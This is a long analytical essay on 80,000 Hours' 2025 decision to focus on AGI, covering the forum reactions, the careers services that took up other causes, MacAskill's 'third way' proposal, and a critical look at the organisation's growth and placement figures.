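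*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay posted on the EA Forum in May 2025, makes a similar complaint. It argues that comparing causes is the core of effective altruism and was always the fundamental purpose of 80,000 Hours, and it treats the refocus as a declaration that this analysis was finished. Koehler disagreed, arguing that every organisation has to aim at some proxy for doing good and that 80,000 Hours had changed its proxy from "career changes" to "people helping AGI go well". Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment to work out which problems within AI most needed more people.

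Koehler also described the web team's internal strategy, which aimed to make readers aware of what AI might do, teach them to think about impact as effective altruists do, and move them into better jobs. Koehler thought all three were worth pursuing, even though this would make the site more complicated and lose some readers, because otherwise people might take any job with "AI safety" in the name without asking whether it helped.

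This is good evidence that the staff still compare problems, but nearly all their comparisons are now between problems within AI, which does little to help a reader choose between AI and malaria.

### The bet on reputation

Harnes feared that if AI levelled off, the refocus could damage 80,000 Hours' credibility for years, and thought a spin-off might protect the trust it had built. SiebeRozendal suspected that this fear had been holding back a lot of the movement's work on AI, and wondered why people counted only the possible losses and not the credit for "correctly calling the biggest cause ever". Messinger accepted that many of the staff would have to make an embarrassing admission that they were wrong if progress stalled, but didn't want to hide what they believed to protect their reputation.

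AI has plainly not levelled off since then, which favours SiebeRozendal's side. But it is harder for 80,000 Hours to earn credit for being right about AI than blame for being wrong. It had ranked AI first since 2016, so it could have claimed to have seen the problem early without giving up its other work. If AI turns out very badly, few people will care about a careers charity's reputation. If AI turns out to be safe, many will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if safety work prevented it.

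Some of the damage does not depend on whether the forecast was right. NickLaing had recommended 80,000 Hours to anyone thinking about their future, even though he found it a bit too focused on AI. He now expected to point people elsewhere. Barbe thought a narrow AI brand might help critics who use the label "TESCREAL" to lump effective altruism with transhumanism and other futurist movements.

Protecting reputation is therefore a better argument for two organisations than the value of the brand. With separate names, a mistake about AI would have harmed the broad service less, and people who disliked the AI work could still have recommended the broad service. The protection would have been incomplete, because journalists would soon have noticed any shared founders or funders.

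### The tone of the announcement

NickLaing called the post "tone deaf" and offered a few sentences with which the staff could have admitted that the decision might hurt people whose work it seemed to sideline, encouraged those people to carry on, and said that the staff could well be wrong. Manuel Allgaier, however, found the post clear and sober, and liked its explicit mention of room for new organisations.

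NickLaing also criticised the post's substance. Its section on what the change meant for other causes left out what NickLaing considered the biggest consequences: people in those causes would lose a leading organisation that had served them, and fewer newcomers might join the movement. NickLaing was sure the staff had discussed all this, but readers couldn't see that they had, so the decision looked less carefully considered than it probably was.

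The next day, Bowerman apologized for not having done more to soften the hurt. Bowerman had come into the movement through global health and was "incredibly grateful" to people working on it. NickLaing found it refreshing that a chief executive would take time to answer comments, and said Bowerman's thanks made a big difference.

Conor Barnes had already come closer to the tone NickLaing wanted by quoting a friend who said, "I hate that this is the timeline we're in." Bowerman said that, in retrospect, the announcement should have had more of that mood. The detailed plans for each programme, which Bowerman posted two weeks later, began with the statement that it is "an unspeakable travesty" that so much preventable suffering goes unaddressed.

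The staff had clearly listened to the criticism of their tone, but they did less about the missing trade-offs. Fenwick acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose part of their traditional audience, which could even reduce their impact on AI. But no one at 80,000 Hours estimated how many future AI safety workers they would lose by no longer attracting people through other causes.

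## Where do people working on other causes now get advice?

Noah Birnbaum, an organiser of the effective altruism (EA) group at the University of Chicago, wrote in the comments under 80,000 Hours' announcement that the group always ended its introductory course by giving students time to apply for a career call with one of 80,000 Hours' advisers. The organisers were already uneasy about this, because they presented the calls as good for every kind of EA career but knew that the advisers leaned towards AI. He said they would probably stop now, and he wasn't sure where to send students instead.

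A former organiser of the same group, henryj, could see how reasonable people had reached the decision, but thought it was a net loss for university groups. The prospect of a personal call was "a powerful carrot" even though few applicants got one, and the application had students do useful exercises. New members who hadn't chosen a cause would need another source of advice.

The Chicago course has about 13 students a quarter. In 2024, 80,000 Hours held about 14 calls for every 100 applications, so if all 13 had applied that year, roughly two would have spoken to an adviser. The group was therefore losing very few calls. The bigger loss was a well-known service it could recommend to everybody, and a reason for students to think about their plans.

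Organisers can replace some of that. At another university, a group that akash helps to run gives each student two compulsory meetings with a mentor. The first is a casual conversation, and the second lasts up to an hour and uses a planning sheet taken from 80,000 Hours. Student mentors can help with graduate school and internships, but few will know what a malaria charity looks for when hiring.

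Jess Binksmith, on behalf of 80,000 Hours, suggested that groups offer students a choice of advising services, send them to EA conferences, and keep using the career guide with a warning about what the organisation might overlook. MichaelStJules proposed using 80,000 Hours for AI and existential risk, Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare, and Probably Good for everything else. Conor Barnes described a similar "trifecta" of job boards, with Probably Good leaning towards global health.

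### Who gives the advice now?

Probably Good is a small nonprofit that advises people across many causes. It had stopped its one-on-one calls but restarted them around the time of 80,000 Hours' announcement. In *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service*, its staff invited people at any stage of their careers to apply, and told an organiser that they could currently take all of Chicago's students. They also thanked 80,000 Hours for its "instrumental" help in designing the service.

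The money for this expansion came before the refocus. Probably Good received a large grant from Coefficient Giving in late 2024, according to *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next* (Probably Good, 2026). The organisation then hired two advisers, and by November 2025 it had roughly doubled its advising capacity.

Animal Advocacy Careers is smaller and more specialised. One of its staff commented under *Why you should apply for career advising* that the team had 100 calls in 2024 and knew of eight career changes that resulted from them.

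| Service | Period | Career calls |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 2024 | 1,317 |
| 80,000 Hours | First quarter of 2026 | About 300 planned, from four advisers |
| Probably Good | Relaunch in 2025 to May 2026 | More than 500 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | 2024 | 100 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | 2025 | Goal of 200 |

Probably Good holds about 450 calls a year, a third of what 80,000 Hours held in 2024. But 80,000 Hours still offers calls. If its higher bar cut them by about 20%, as it said in mid-2025, that removed around 260 a year, which is fewer than Probably Good provides. It is less clear whether people in other causes get as many calls as before, because some of Probably Good's callers want to work on AI, and 80,000 Hours has probably also shifted some of its remaining calls from people in other causes to AI candidates.

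Probably Good's job board may now list more vacancies than 80,000 Hours' board, but a charity that recruits through it will reach far fewer people. Probably Good (2026), in *Probably Good's Quick takes*, reported more than 1,200 open roles in January and more than 1,600 by the end of May. 80,000 Hours listed 5,498 vacancies over the whole of 2024, which is only about 900 at any one time if a typical vacancy stays up for two months. Probably Good's users click on jobs about 150,000 times a year, compared with 960,000 clicks on 80,000 Hours' board in 2024.

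Probably Good's growth rates need the same caution. It counts more than 85 people it helped into impactful careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, so the earlier figure was about five. The staff ask people how likely they were to make the change anyway, and describe this method as a work in progress. Such counts can also shrink. High Impact Professionals, another small careers organisation, removed some career changes from its total after they fell through.

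Probably Good's advisers offer something close to what Ben Plaut feared 80,000 Hours was giving up, which is help with doing good as the client understands it. They talk to people who want a broad view across causes, and may then refer them to a specialist. One client, Daniel Barham, commented under *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (Probably Good, 2025) that the adviser had made a real effort to understand his values and "meet me where I am". One client's comment is weak evidence, but it describes the style of advice that Jason had contrasted with recruiting.

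Probably Good also writes the kind of article that 80,000 Hours has stopped writing. It has had a section on climate change since 2023, and in February 2026 it published an introduction to farmed animal welfare that covers fish, crustaceans and insects as well as the usual farm animals. These are mostly introductions. Ruth, the vet in the earlier example, would learn little from the farmed animals article and would do better to ask Animal Advocacy Careers for a call.

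In May 2026, Probably Good's staff wrote that AI systems at or above human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade", and recommended careers in preparing for them. They seem to agree with much of 80,000 Hours' forecast, but they still offer advice on a broad range of causes. This is easier for them because 80,000 Hours already covers AI so thoroughly.

Some gaps remain. 80,000 Hours had suggested a separate careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security, but nobody in the thread offered to start one. The 80,000 Hours job board still covers both fields. Manuel Allgaier suggested a service for school leavers deciding whether, where and what to study, but was unlikely to work on it himself soon.

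Careers advice outside AI also depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' main funder, supports Probably Good and has given High Impact Professionals a grant that extends its funding by two years. High Impact Professionals ran all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this work, several of these services could shrink at once.

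### Why didn't the Centre for Effective Altruism step in?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences, was the obvious candidate to take over. Ula Zarosa asked its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, whether CEA should quickly create a job board, articles and an advising service for all causes.

Robinson wanted these things to exist but doubted that CEA should host them. CEA had other priorities and no significant staff or infrastructure for careers articles and advising, so building them would be "a major lift". Robinson hoped that Probably Good would do much of the work. CEA had also recently begun to run the EA Opportunity Board, which lists openings and might include more jobs from other causes.

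This was a sensible answer at the time, because Probably Good had a grant and was already restarting its calls, while CEA would have had to hire a team first. But it left CEA, the movement's central organisation, without a careers service just as it was preparing to bring in more people.

CEA had committed to what Robinson calls a "principles-first" approach, which treats effective altruism as a way of asking how best to help others that shouldn't be equated with any single cause, including AI safety. Robinson's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, commented on the announcement that CEA would keep this approach and try to get more people to put the principles into practice. Howie didn't think 80,000 Hours had abandoned those principles, because its staff had changed their plans in response to new information. He was sad that 80,000 Hours would do less for effective altruism directly, and acknowledged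 that CEA might have to fill some of the gaps.

Eight days after the refocus, CEA published a strategy for building "sustainable momentum" in the EA community. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a 2026 essay by someone who managed grants at CEA's EA Infrastructure Fund until March of that year, criticises CEA's focus on growth. It also argues that the FTX collapse damaged trust in the movement as well as its brand, and that CEA prioritises a positive story about effective altruism over an accurate one.

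If CEA succeeds in attracting newcomers, the shortage of advice will become more serious. Many of them will want career advice and will face the same question Birnbaum's students did.

### Is the comparison of causes finished?

After effective altruism's best-known careers organisation chose AI, some of the distress in 2025 was about what the movement was for. Plaut thought effective altruism was special because it was a question and not an ideology, but the announcement sounded like "Good news everyone, we figured out how to do the most good". Another commenter, akash, welcomed the attention to AI but expected more dissatisfaction among people in other causes, who already felt that AI safety took too much of the movement's money and talent.

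Seven weeks later, Mjreard made the charge more forcefully in *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describing a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. In Mjreard's view, these people thought the movement had pointed them to the right problem and had nothing more to teach them.

Arden Koehler denied that 80,000 Hours considered the analysis finished, but shared several of the essay's worries and also wanted more research comparing causes. Koehler thought effective altruists would always struggle to stay open to new causes while focusing enough on their chosen ones to achieve anything.

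In another comment, Koehler accepted that short timelines leave less room for debate and that people could reasonably be sad about this, but said that effective altruism had always been about doing good as well as discussing it. Later in 2025, Koehler argued in a memo written in a personal capacity that the web team should keep teaching the movement's ideas and encouraging readers to join it, partly because this would help AGI go well.

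Those ideas can help a student compare malaria with AI, but the student also needs to know which malaria charities are hiring and what skills those charities lack.

### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025, 80,000 Hours co-founder William MacAskill proposed that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with AGI while continuing its work on the older causes (MacAskill, 2025, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*). The transition, as he saw it, includes many problems that AI safety researchers usually leave out. He disagreed with effective altruists who thought the movement had done its job by spotting AI early and could now fade away, and with those who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

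His list of problems included AI-enabled coups, AI welfare, the preservation of democracy, space governance, and "AI character" (how AI systems should behave in the situations they will face). He thought perhaps 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on causes outside the established ones, rising to 30% or more. He suggested that these causes might make up 30% of the content of introductory courses, and that about half of the movement's online debate could be about the transition to AGI.

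MacAskill argued that an extra person would usually do more good in these areas than in technical AI safety. Safety researchers can train through well-funded fellowships, and some employers offer them starting packages worth around $1 million a year, including shares, while hardly anyone trains people to prevent AI-enabled coups. But few organisations exist to employ people in these areas, which MacAskill called the biggest reason for caution. He compared the situation to AI risk and biosecurity in about 2014, and expected most interested people to take other jobs for now and move later, though they may have little time to do so if AGI is five years away.

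He strongly supported the principles-first approach, but worried that people used it as cover for promoting the "same old cause-areas we always had". He compared a principled focus on AI to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs companies in any industry but had recently given most of its places to AI companies because it expected the largest returns there. However, he thought it would be a mistake for everyone in effective altruism to adopt an AI-centred worldview.

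He also doubted that growth should be the first priority. He sketched the movement's output as

V = A K^α L^(1−α)

where V is the good it does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A stands for its culture, institutions and knowledge. If money and labour both double, an extra worker adds as much as before, but any given improvement in A is worth twice as much. MacAskill expected billions of dollars in new donations from people with shares in AI companies, so he wanted more attention to how well the movement chooses its work. The formula doesn't show that anyone knows how to improve A, though, and MacAskill conceded that this kind of progress is hard to measure.

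One commenter thought MacAskill was undervaluing people already doing good in familiar causes, and pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill replied that effective altruists ask whether they are doing the *most* good, and that the right priorities were unlikely to stay the same through two decades of very rapid change. His reply assumes that change will come, but he also wanted the movement to be able to cope if it didn't, and planned to reassess his own focus after five years.

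80,000 Hours already covers much of his list, and he noted that the organisation had "moved significantly in this direction". He discussed AI character again in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The two differ more over the older causes, which MacAskill wants the movement to keep and 80,000 Hours leaves to others.

MacAskill's proposal would also change what university groups do. AI safety groups have been displacing EA groups on many campuses, and he thought this was probably a mistake, at least in how far it had gone. A typical member is about 20 and needs three years before making a real contribution to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. On MacAskill's median timeline, that student would have only a few years to do useful work, and almost none if AGI comes sooner. Work on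 democracy or the rights of AI systems would still matter after researchers had solved alignment.

The best counterargument he had heard was that interest in AI safety is booming, and a campus without a dedicated group misses out on it. He therefore suggested that universities have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events. At a small university, the same few students may run both.

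## What do the results so far show?

80,000 Hours has grown since the refocus, and its audience grew much faster in 2025, mostly because of a single film. The organisation also knows of several hundred people who found jobs or other openings through it, though it counts them in ways that are hard to compare. It is less clear how much of this came from focusing on AI, because a lot else changed in the same year.

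Most of the figures come from 80,000 Hours itself. It wasn't raising money in 2025 and considered not publishing a review that year. It settled on a short one in September, and warned in it that keeping it brief had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. This was partly because problems are harder to write about clearly, and partly because the programme updates mainly covered 2025, which had gone fairly well so far.

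### A larger staff

80,000 Hours reached 50 "primary staff" in early 2026, about a third more than its 36.8 full-time equivalents in 2024, but the 2024 figure also includes contractors and some of Effective Ventures' staff. The primary staff count rose partly because two long-standing podcast contractors became primary staff.

Fifteen of the 50 staff work in operations, more than in any other team. The podcast, video and web teams have 17 between them, and career services has 12. Until April 2025, Effective Ventures handled much of the organisation's finance, personnel and governance work, so some of the new operations staff replaced people employed there. The number of people who write, record or give advice has probably grown more slowly than the total number of staff.

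80,000 Hours has kept trying to hire. In May 2026, Koehler advertised eight posts and called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks. A commenter asked why such a central organisation had only 50 staff after 15 years. 80,000 Hours attributed this to several changes of chief executive and a policy of hiring slowly with a high bar, which the staff had probably taken too far. They now think not growing earlier was likely a mistake.

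In August, De Santis advertised six more kinds of role, in headhunting and on the podcast. By November, applications for a general counsel had closed, according to the 80,000 Hours website. The advertisements show that the organisation wants to grow, but not how many people have joined. One advertisement mentions four podcast hosts, so the two recruited for the spring had presumably started.

### Where did the extra attention come from?

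80,000 Hours measures attention in "engagement hours", its estimate of the time people spend on its website, videos, podcast, books and audio articles. The estimate excludes the job board, advising calls and most time from paid marketing. The total rose by 30%, from about 446,000 hours in 2022 to 579,000 in 2024. By September 2025, that year's total was already more than double the 2024 figure, or over 1.15 million hours.

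At its mid-2025 pace, the podcast would have reached about 370,000 hours by the end of August. The website would have added about 105,000 if people used it as much as in 2024. These rough estimates leave nearly 700,000 hours for video, more than half of the total. Most of those hours must have come from the film about *AI 2027*, which had 5.1 million views. That works out at roughly eight minutes per view of a 34-minute film.

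The eight-minute average probably combines many people who left almost at once with a smaller number who watched to the end. One person watching an hour-long film about AI risk adds as much to the total hours as 60 one-minute visits. That person might go on to look for a job in the field, but the short visits are unlikely to change anyone's career.

The organisation had recently learned from its advertising that a large audience can be a poor guide to impact. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos. Newsletter subscribers rose from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, and the results generally met or exceeded the marketing team's expectations. But in the second quarter of 2025, an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the staff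 wanted. They cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and turned to unpaid methods, starting with video.

After the cut, the newsletter grew more slowly and website visits fell, but if the analysis was right, the lost attention was worth less than it cost. The video hours are also hard to interpret, because in September 2025 nobody yet knew whether viewers were more promising than the people who had clicked on advertisements.

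### What does an hour cost?

In a comment on 80,000 Hours' EA Forum summary of the review, Vasco Grilo divided the organisation's costs by its engagement hours and got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18.00 for 2024. The same method gives about $17.10 for 2023, so most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023.

This is a useful baseline, but it overstates what 80,000 Hours pays to produce an hour of reading or listening. The costs cover the whole organisation, including advisers and headhunters, whose work adds nothing to the hours. They also include marketing, but the hours exclude most of the time that paid marketing brings in. Without the marketing budget, the 2024 figure falls to just under $13.

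The cost per hour very probably fell in 2025. For it to have stayed at $18, the organisation would have had to spend more than $20 million, twice as much as in 2024. But its staff grew by perhaps a third, and it was cutting its marketing budget by two-thirds. Calculating an exact figure will require a full year's accounts, and in early 2026 the finance staff were preparing for their first audit since the organisation became independent.

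Even if the average cost per hour of viewing fell, the next film could still be expensive for the attention it gets. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says that an extra user of its website, job board or videos costs it approximately nothing, so when a film becomes popular, viewing hours rise while costs barely change. A film that cost as much to make but drew a tenth of the audience would cost ten times as much per hour.

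### How many people found jobs?

80,000 Hours also counts placements, which are cases where someone takes a job or other opportunity that one of its services helped them find. Its main published counts differ in what they include.

| Service and period | Known placements | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Job board, 2024 | 142 people | They found the opportunity on the board |
| Job board, employer survey reported in early 2026 | About 181 newly learned of | The placement was "attributable" to the board |
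| Headhunting, 2023 to September 2025 | 24, from 491 searches | The search made some difference to who was hired |
| Headhunting, 2025 to August 2026 | More than 40 people | The service "helped place" them |

The job board's 142 placements include fellowships, volunteer positions, scholarships and grants as well as jobs, so fewer than 142 people are in permanent posts. Some of the other placements are still important. For example, a fellowship can be the usual way into a field such as AI policy.

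The job board team approached 91 organisations for its employer survey and learned of about 181 placements it hadn't known about. It did not say that all of them had happened in the past year, so adding them to the 2025 total would be a mistake. Staff never hear about many job board placements. In the 2025 review, they thought the true number might be up to three times what they had recorded, which would raise the 2024 figure from 142 to as many as 426.

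Forty-five organisations gave usable answers about the quality of applicants, and people who had come through the job board made up about 21% of their top candidates. That is a large share for one website, though top candidates aren't always hired. Employers who find the board useful may also have been more likely to answer. If the other 46 organisations recruited on a similar scale and found no top candidates through the board, the share across all 91 would be about 10%, which would still be respectable.

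Employers also received more weak applications through the board than in 2024, although their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. Employers have to read these applications, so the board can place more people and still take up more of their time.

About one headhunting search in 20 led to a placement that 80,000 Hours knew of by September 2025. Even if all 491 searches had taken five hours, the most that a search needed before automation, the team would have spent about 100 hours searching per known placement. This excludes the work of building the database and managing the programme, but it is still a modest amount of time for filling an important job. Some later searches may also have led to jobs after the review came out.

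The review reports that people who had advising calls rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness in 2024, compared with 5.91 in 2020. Clients evidently like the service, but the rating doesn't measure whether they changed jobs afterward. By November 2026, anyone could also use a free AI career adviser on the website without applying, so the number of calls reflects a smaller share of the advice 80,000 Hours gives.

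### Would they have got the jobs anyway?

80,000 Hours says the searches for the 24 headhunting placements had "some search-counterfactual effect", meaning an effect compared with what would have happened without the service. It gives a fuller explanation for 15 cases in 2025, in which the employer hired someone it hadn't been considering and who hadn't applied by another route. The staff concluded that each of these people took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled".

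The evidence they describe supports a weaker conclusion. If an employer hadn't heard of a candidate, it probably wouldn't have hired that candidate, but it may well have hired somebody else. Take Daniel, the civil servant in the earlier example, and suppose he gets an AI policy job through the headhunters. With some made-up numbers, the result looks like this:

- With the search, Daniel does 10 units of good in the new job, and the runner-up does 4 in a different one, for a total of 14.
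- Without the search, the runner-up does 8 in the policy job and Daniel does 3 in the civil service, for a total of 11.

The search therefore adds 3 units, even though Daniel does 10 in his new job. If the job would have stayed empty without the search, the total would otherwise have been only 7, and the search would have added 7. The 15 cases could be worth twice as much under one assumption as under the other, and an outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth.

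The job board count uses a looser test. It includes people who found an opportunity there even if they would have seen it elsewhere a day later. The figure of more than 40 headhunting placements comes from a recruitment post that gives no criterion for counting them. Because of this, and because the two periods overlap, the difference between 24 and 40 doesn't measure a year's progress.

A simple count also treats every placement as equally valuable, though 80,000 Hours believes that a few people often have most of the impact. Suppose one placement in 20 is worth 50 ordinary ones. A group of 24 would then have about a 30% chance of containing no exceptional placements, in which case it would be worth 24 ordinary placements. A group of 24 with two exceptional placements would be worth 122. The staff can look into individual cases and judge which matter most, but readers see only the total.

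### How much was due to the refocus?

Several changes that could have improved the results began before March 2025, including the video programme and the filming of podcast interviews. Over the two years to mid-2025, staff more than halved the time needed to run the job board, while clicks doubled. 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first, so its video team would quite possibly have made a film about AI under the old strategy too.

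Automation accounts for much of the rise in headhunting searches, and the new strategy had little effect on which jobs the team tried to fill. The number of placements per search has not clearly risen. The team ran 227 searches in 2023 and 2024, and about 264 in 2025 by the time of the review. If the total of 24 placements includes the 15 from 2025, the rate rose from about 4 per 100 searches to nearly 6. These numbers are small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance, and some people placed in 2025 may have come from searches in 2024.

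Demand for the services and the number of jobs in AI safety and policy also grew. If employers advertise twice as many such jobs, a job board can place twice as many people without getting any better. Many people are already worried about AI, as Wiblin pointed out, and they are more likely to watch a film about its dangers, whoever makes it.

Among similar organisations that kept a broad focus, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is probably the closest comparison to 80,000 Hours. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programmes in 2025. CEA therefore grew without concentrating on AI, but it had also set out to grow, and it counts people, while 80,000 Hours counts hours. A general revival of interest in effective altruism might account for some of 80,000 Hours' growth, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling of its audience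 in eight or nine months.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the refocus. 80,000 Hours' announced goals included automation and extra staff. If these count, the refocus is partly responsible for the faster searches and the extra videos. But an organisation could do all of that while still covering malaria and factory farming, so those results aren't evidence of whether dropping other causes was a good idea, which is what most critics disputed.

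Six months after the announcement, staff thought the change had gone well internally, with more energy and excitement and meaningful changes to teams' priorities. This fits calebp's argument that a coherent mission makes an organisation easier to run. We would also expect a favourable view from people who had chosen the strategy and still worked there.

### How much can outsiders check?

80,000 Hours evaluates its impact mainly through its own central team. In 2025 it hired Victoria Brook to lead this analysis full time, which should help the staff notice when a programme isn't working, as they did with the advertisements. But outsiders see little of the underlying data. In a discussion of its fundraising before the refocus, 80,000 Hours told a commenter that much of the data contained personal details or came from other people's analyses that it couldn't share. The staff believed that money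 spent on its growth was well above the usual bar for cost-effectiveness, but found it hard to convey how far above.

80,000 Hours has a good reason to protect the privacy of the people it advises. It could still publish totals by cause and explain how it judges what would have happened without its help, since neither would identify anyone.

80,000 Hours' public reports have also become shorter. According to its *Organisational reviews* page, the 2013–14 review had a separate impact evaluation, while the organisation now publishes updates every six months. In early September 2026, the latest update on that page covered the second half of 2025, so there are few published results from 2026, when AI was improving fastest and most of the new staff would have been settling in.

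The EA Survey can't fill this gap yet. *EA Survey 2022* reported that 58% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in the movement. The figure was 59% in 2024, so its influence was roughly steady before the refocus. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* gave 31 December 2024 as the planned closing date, nearly three months before the announcement. In February 2026, Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still summarised results from 2024, and a reader asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

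Even a new survey would show a change slowly, because most respondents would have joined before the refocus. If a fifth of them had joined since, and only 30% of those newcomers credited 80,000 Hours instead of 60%, the overall figure would fall by six percentage points. The newcomers' answers alone would be much more informative.

Nobody has published a figure for what other causes have lost. The loss is hard to measure because people who would have changed careers after reading a new article on farmed animals, for example, can't report that the article was missing. Job placements would be easier to measure. The 2025 review lists the organisations where people found work through its job board from 2018 to 2024, and a similar list for later years would show whether animal and global health charities were hiring fewer people through it.
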